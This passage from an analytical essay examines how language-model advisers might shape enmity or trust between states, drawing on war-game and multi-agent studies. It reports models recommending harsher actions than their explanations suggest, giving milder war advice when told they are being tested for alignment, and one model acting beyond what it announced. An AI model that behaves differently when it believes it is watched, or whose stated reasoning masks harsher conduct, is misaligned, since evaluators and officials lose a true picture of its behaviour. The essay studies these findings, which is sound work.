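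The United States got the most forceful advice in 2025 and the least in 2026. The results don't contradict each other, because the earlier scenarios concerned force in general and the later ones nuclear weapons, but they make it hard to say that models associate the United States with either aggression or restraint. The answers also varied when a question was repeated. When the researchers asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases, and in 24% it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once could mistake a chance result for a considered judgement.

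Models can also sound more peaceful than the actions they recommend. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six models with students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. The models' explanations stressed stability and cooperation, but their actions became significantly harsher in the second round. Ming officials likewise used Confucian language to justify policies that came from a much harsher tradition.

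Adding one sentence to a prompt can make a model's advice about war milder. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked twenty models how willing they would be, as a country's leader, to start a war. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average answer was 21. It fell to 7 when the prompt began "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's score went down. The chance of success was the strongest influence on seventeen models' answers without that sentence, but with it, civilian deaths were the strongest influence for twelve, mainly because the chance of success had less effect.

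A government that tested an adviser openly before buying it might see a milder system than the one its staff would later use, though Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were deceiving anyone. The result also illustrates the difference between behaviour and identity. The models' behaviour depended on a sentence in their instructions, but a state that had really stopped seeing its neighbour as an enemy would not start again over such a small change.

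### Conventions among software agents

Groups of models can also develop shared expectations. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired agents at random and asked each to pick a name from a list. Both agents gained points if their names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent had access only to its own recent rounds and had no information that it belonged to a larger group, yet whole populations settled on one name. Some groups came to favour a particular name even though the agents had shown no preference individually, and a large enough minority that kept using another name could get the rest to switch.

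*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a richer simulated society, in which agents gather energy, reproduce and die, and leave texts that later agents can read and change. Agents that run out of energy disappear, while successful ideas can outlast the agents that wrote them down. These processes roughly correspond to Wendt's natural and cultural selection. The agents developed cooperative norms and a division of labour, and made attempts at government. The researchers traced differences between runs to particular inventions and forms of organization.

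This is weak evidence about states. The agents had learned from human writing, which is full of conventions, so they may have copied human habits rather than developing them independently. They also began with a common language, which Ego and Alter lacked, and didn't have to answer to a parliament or an army. In the naming game, no agent had a reason to prefer disagreement, and a wrong guess lost a few points, whereas a state that wrongly trusts its neighbour may lose its independence.

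Such simulations also provide little evidence about identity, because in most of them the underlying model stays the same and only the text it reads changes. If someone erased an agent's memory, it would behave as it did at the start. The experiments show that shared expectations can form without a central authority, but few realists would deny that.

### How AI could reduce enmity

Rendall and colleagues suggest, without testing these ideas, that very advanced AI might help states get along by monitoring arms agreements, making misreadings less likely and allowing states to make binding commitments. Any of these would change a culture in Wendt's sense only if both sides came to see each other differently and each knew that the other had.

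**Monitoring** could change how states behave without changing how they see each other. In the earlier assurance game, a state needed less confidence in its neighbour to hold back if it risked losing only a border district, not its independence. An AI system that compared satellite images every day might give the state enough warning to rearm, which would reduce what it risked by holding back.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a rival breaks an agreement in 2% of months, and the system detects 90% of violations but also raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when the rival complies. Only about 27% of its alarms would then be real. A friendly government would probably ask for an explanation, while one that saw the rival as an enemy might take the alarm as proof of a violation. Both governments would therefore need to accept the system's limits, and running it together would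 help. AI would be especially hard to monitor because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it is much harder to count than planes or missiles.

**Fewer misreadings** would help most where two peaceful states fear each other by mistake. AI advisers could help here because they don't get tired or lose face. But Payne's models made errors that diplomats would recognize. Claude often did more than it had announced. Payne considers this part of a deliberate strategy, but GPT-5.2 took it for poor judgement. In one game, Claude observed that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it recognized that both sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway.

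Real events are harder still. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models on the early stages of that year's war in the Middle East, giving them only the information available at each moment. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones involving several parties. Good advice may also have little effect on governments, most of which make decisions about adversaries in groups. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) cites a study by Wayne and colleagues in which groups at first judged an adversary more determined than individuals did, and changed their minds less when they got new information.

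If only one state corrected a false fear of the other, the two would not yet share a new idea. But its milder conduct would give the other state some evidence of peaceful intentions, which could start the exchange Wendt describes. If the other state really did want conquest, a more accurate reading of its intentions would only confirm the enmity.

**Binding commitments** could answer Copeland's hardest objection, that a peaceful state may turn aggressive after a coup or an election. Suppose two states let an AI system control their missile stores, and neither could open its own without the other's consent. A new government would inherit the restriction. But the two states would have to trust the system more than they trusted each other, and each would worry that the other had found a way to bypass it.

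Such a commitment might even make friendship harder to reach. Wendt thinks that states learn to trust each other partly by seeing that others keep the rules when they could break them. A state that cannot break a rule shows nothing about its intentions by keeping it. This is compliance at the first degree, and it could last for decades without either state changing its view of the other. Rendall and colleagues add that binding commitments would also help states coerce each other, since a threat is more credible if the state making it can't withdraw it.

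### How AI could increase enmity

Automated warfare may leave leaders less time to decide. A minister who has six minutes to respond, rather than six hours, may have to accept whatever the system reports instead of telephoning the other capital. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons do not solve this problem, because the person making the final decision may still depend entirely on a machine for information. Payne's deadlines limited how long the game lasted, not how long a model could think, so they are not evidence about the effects of having less time to decide.

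Haste can cause a war without any shared idea beforehand that the two states are enemies, though they may come to see each other that way afterwards. If one state's automated defences sank the other's ship by mistake, whether the victim believed the apology would depend heavily on how it already saw the other state.

AI could also repeat one hostile assumption across a whole government. Suppose ten analysts each have a 20% chance of mistaking a military exercise for preparations to attack. If they work independently, the chance that at least six make this mistake is about 0.6%. If they all rely on one AI assessment that is just as likely to be wrong, the chance rises to 20%. The minister would then receive ten matching reports and might think that ten people had each checked independently. Because the model's answers vary, asking it several times would reveal some errors, but not an assumption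 that it makes every time.

If both governments used the same model, or models trained on much the same text, they could both come to see their relationship as hostile. That would nearly meet Wendt's requirement for shared ideas, but each side would also have to know what the other expected, which it would soon learn if both acted on the advice.

National models would work differently, because each would reflect one state's view of its rival. So far, the evidence that models differ in this way is weak. Solopova and colleagues cite research finding that geopolitical biases vary with the language and the model. But in the 2026 nuclear benchmark, the Chinese models GLM and DeepSeek recommended nuclear options more often than most models, while ERNIE, also Chinese, did so least often. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not attribute the differences to the developers' countries.

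Governments may create such models on purpose. The remedy proposed in the 2025 benchmark for unwanted bias was to fine-tune models, or train them further, to fit each institution's aims and doctrine. This makes sense for an air force that wants a predictable assistant. But if the United States and China each treat the other as the main threat in their doctrine, each side's adviser will start from that premise. Their expectations would match without either side having agreed to any rule. Fiammenghi refuses to call this kind of mutual fear a common culture, but it could still become a self-fulfilling prophecy, as the story of an AI race might.

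Most of these experiments tested models without the officials who would use them, so they can't show whether a government would come to see a rival the way a model portrays it. Researchers could give two groups of officials briefings that differed only in how hostile they made a rival appear, then stop the briefings after a year. If both groups soon judged the rival similarly again, the advice would have changed only their behaviour. If the group given the more hostile briefings kept treating the rival as an enemy, the advice would have begun to change how those officials saw their own country's role.
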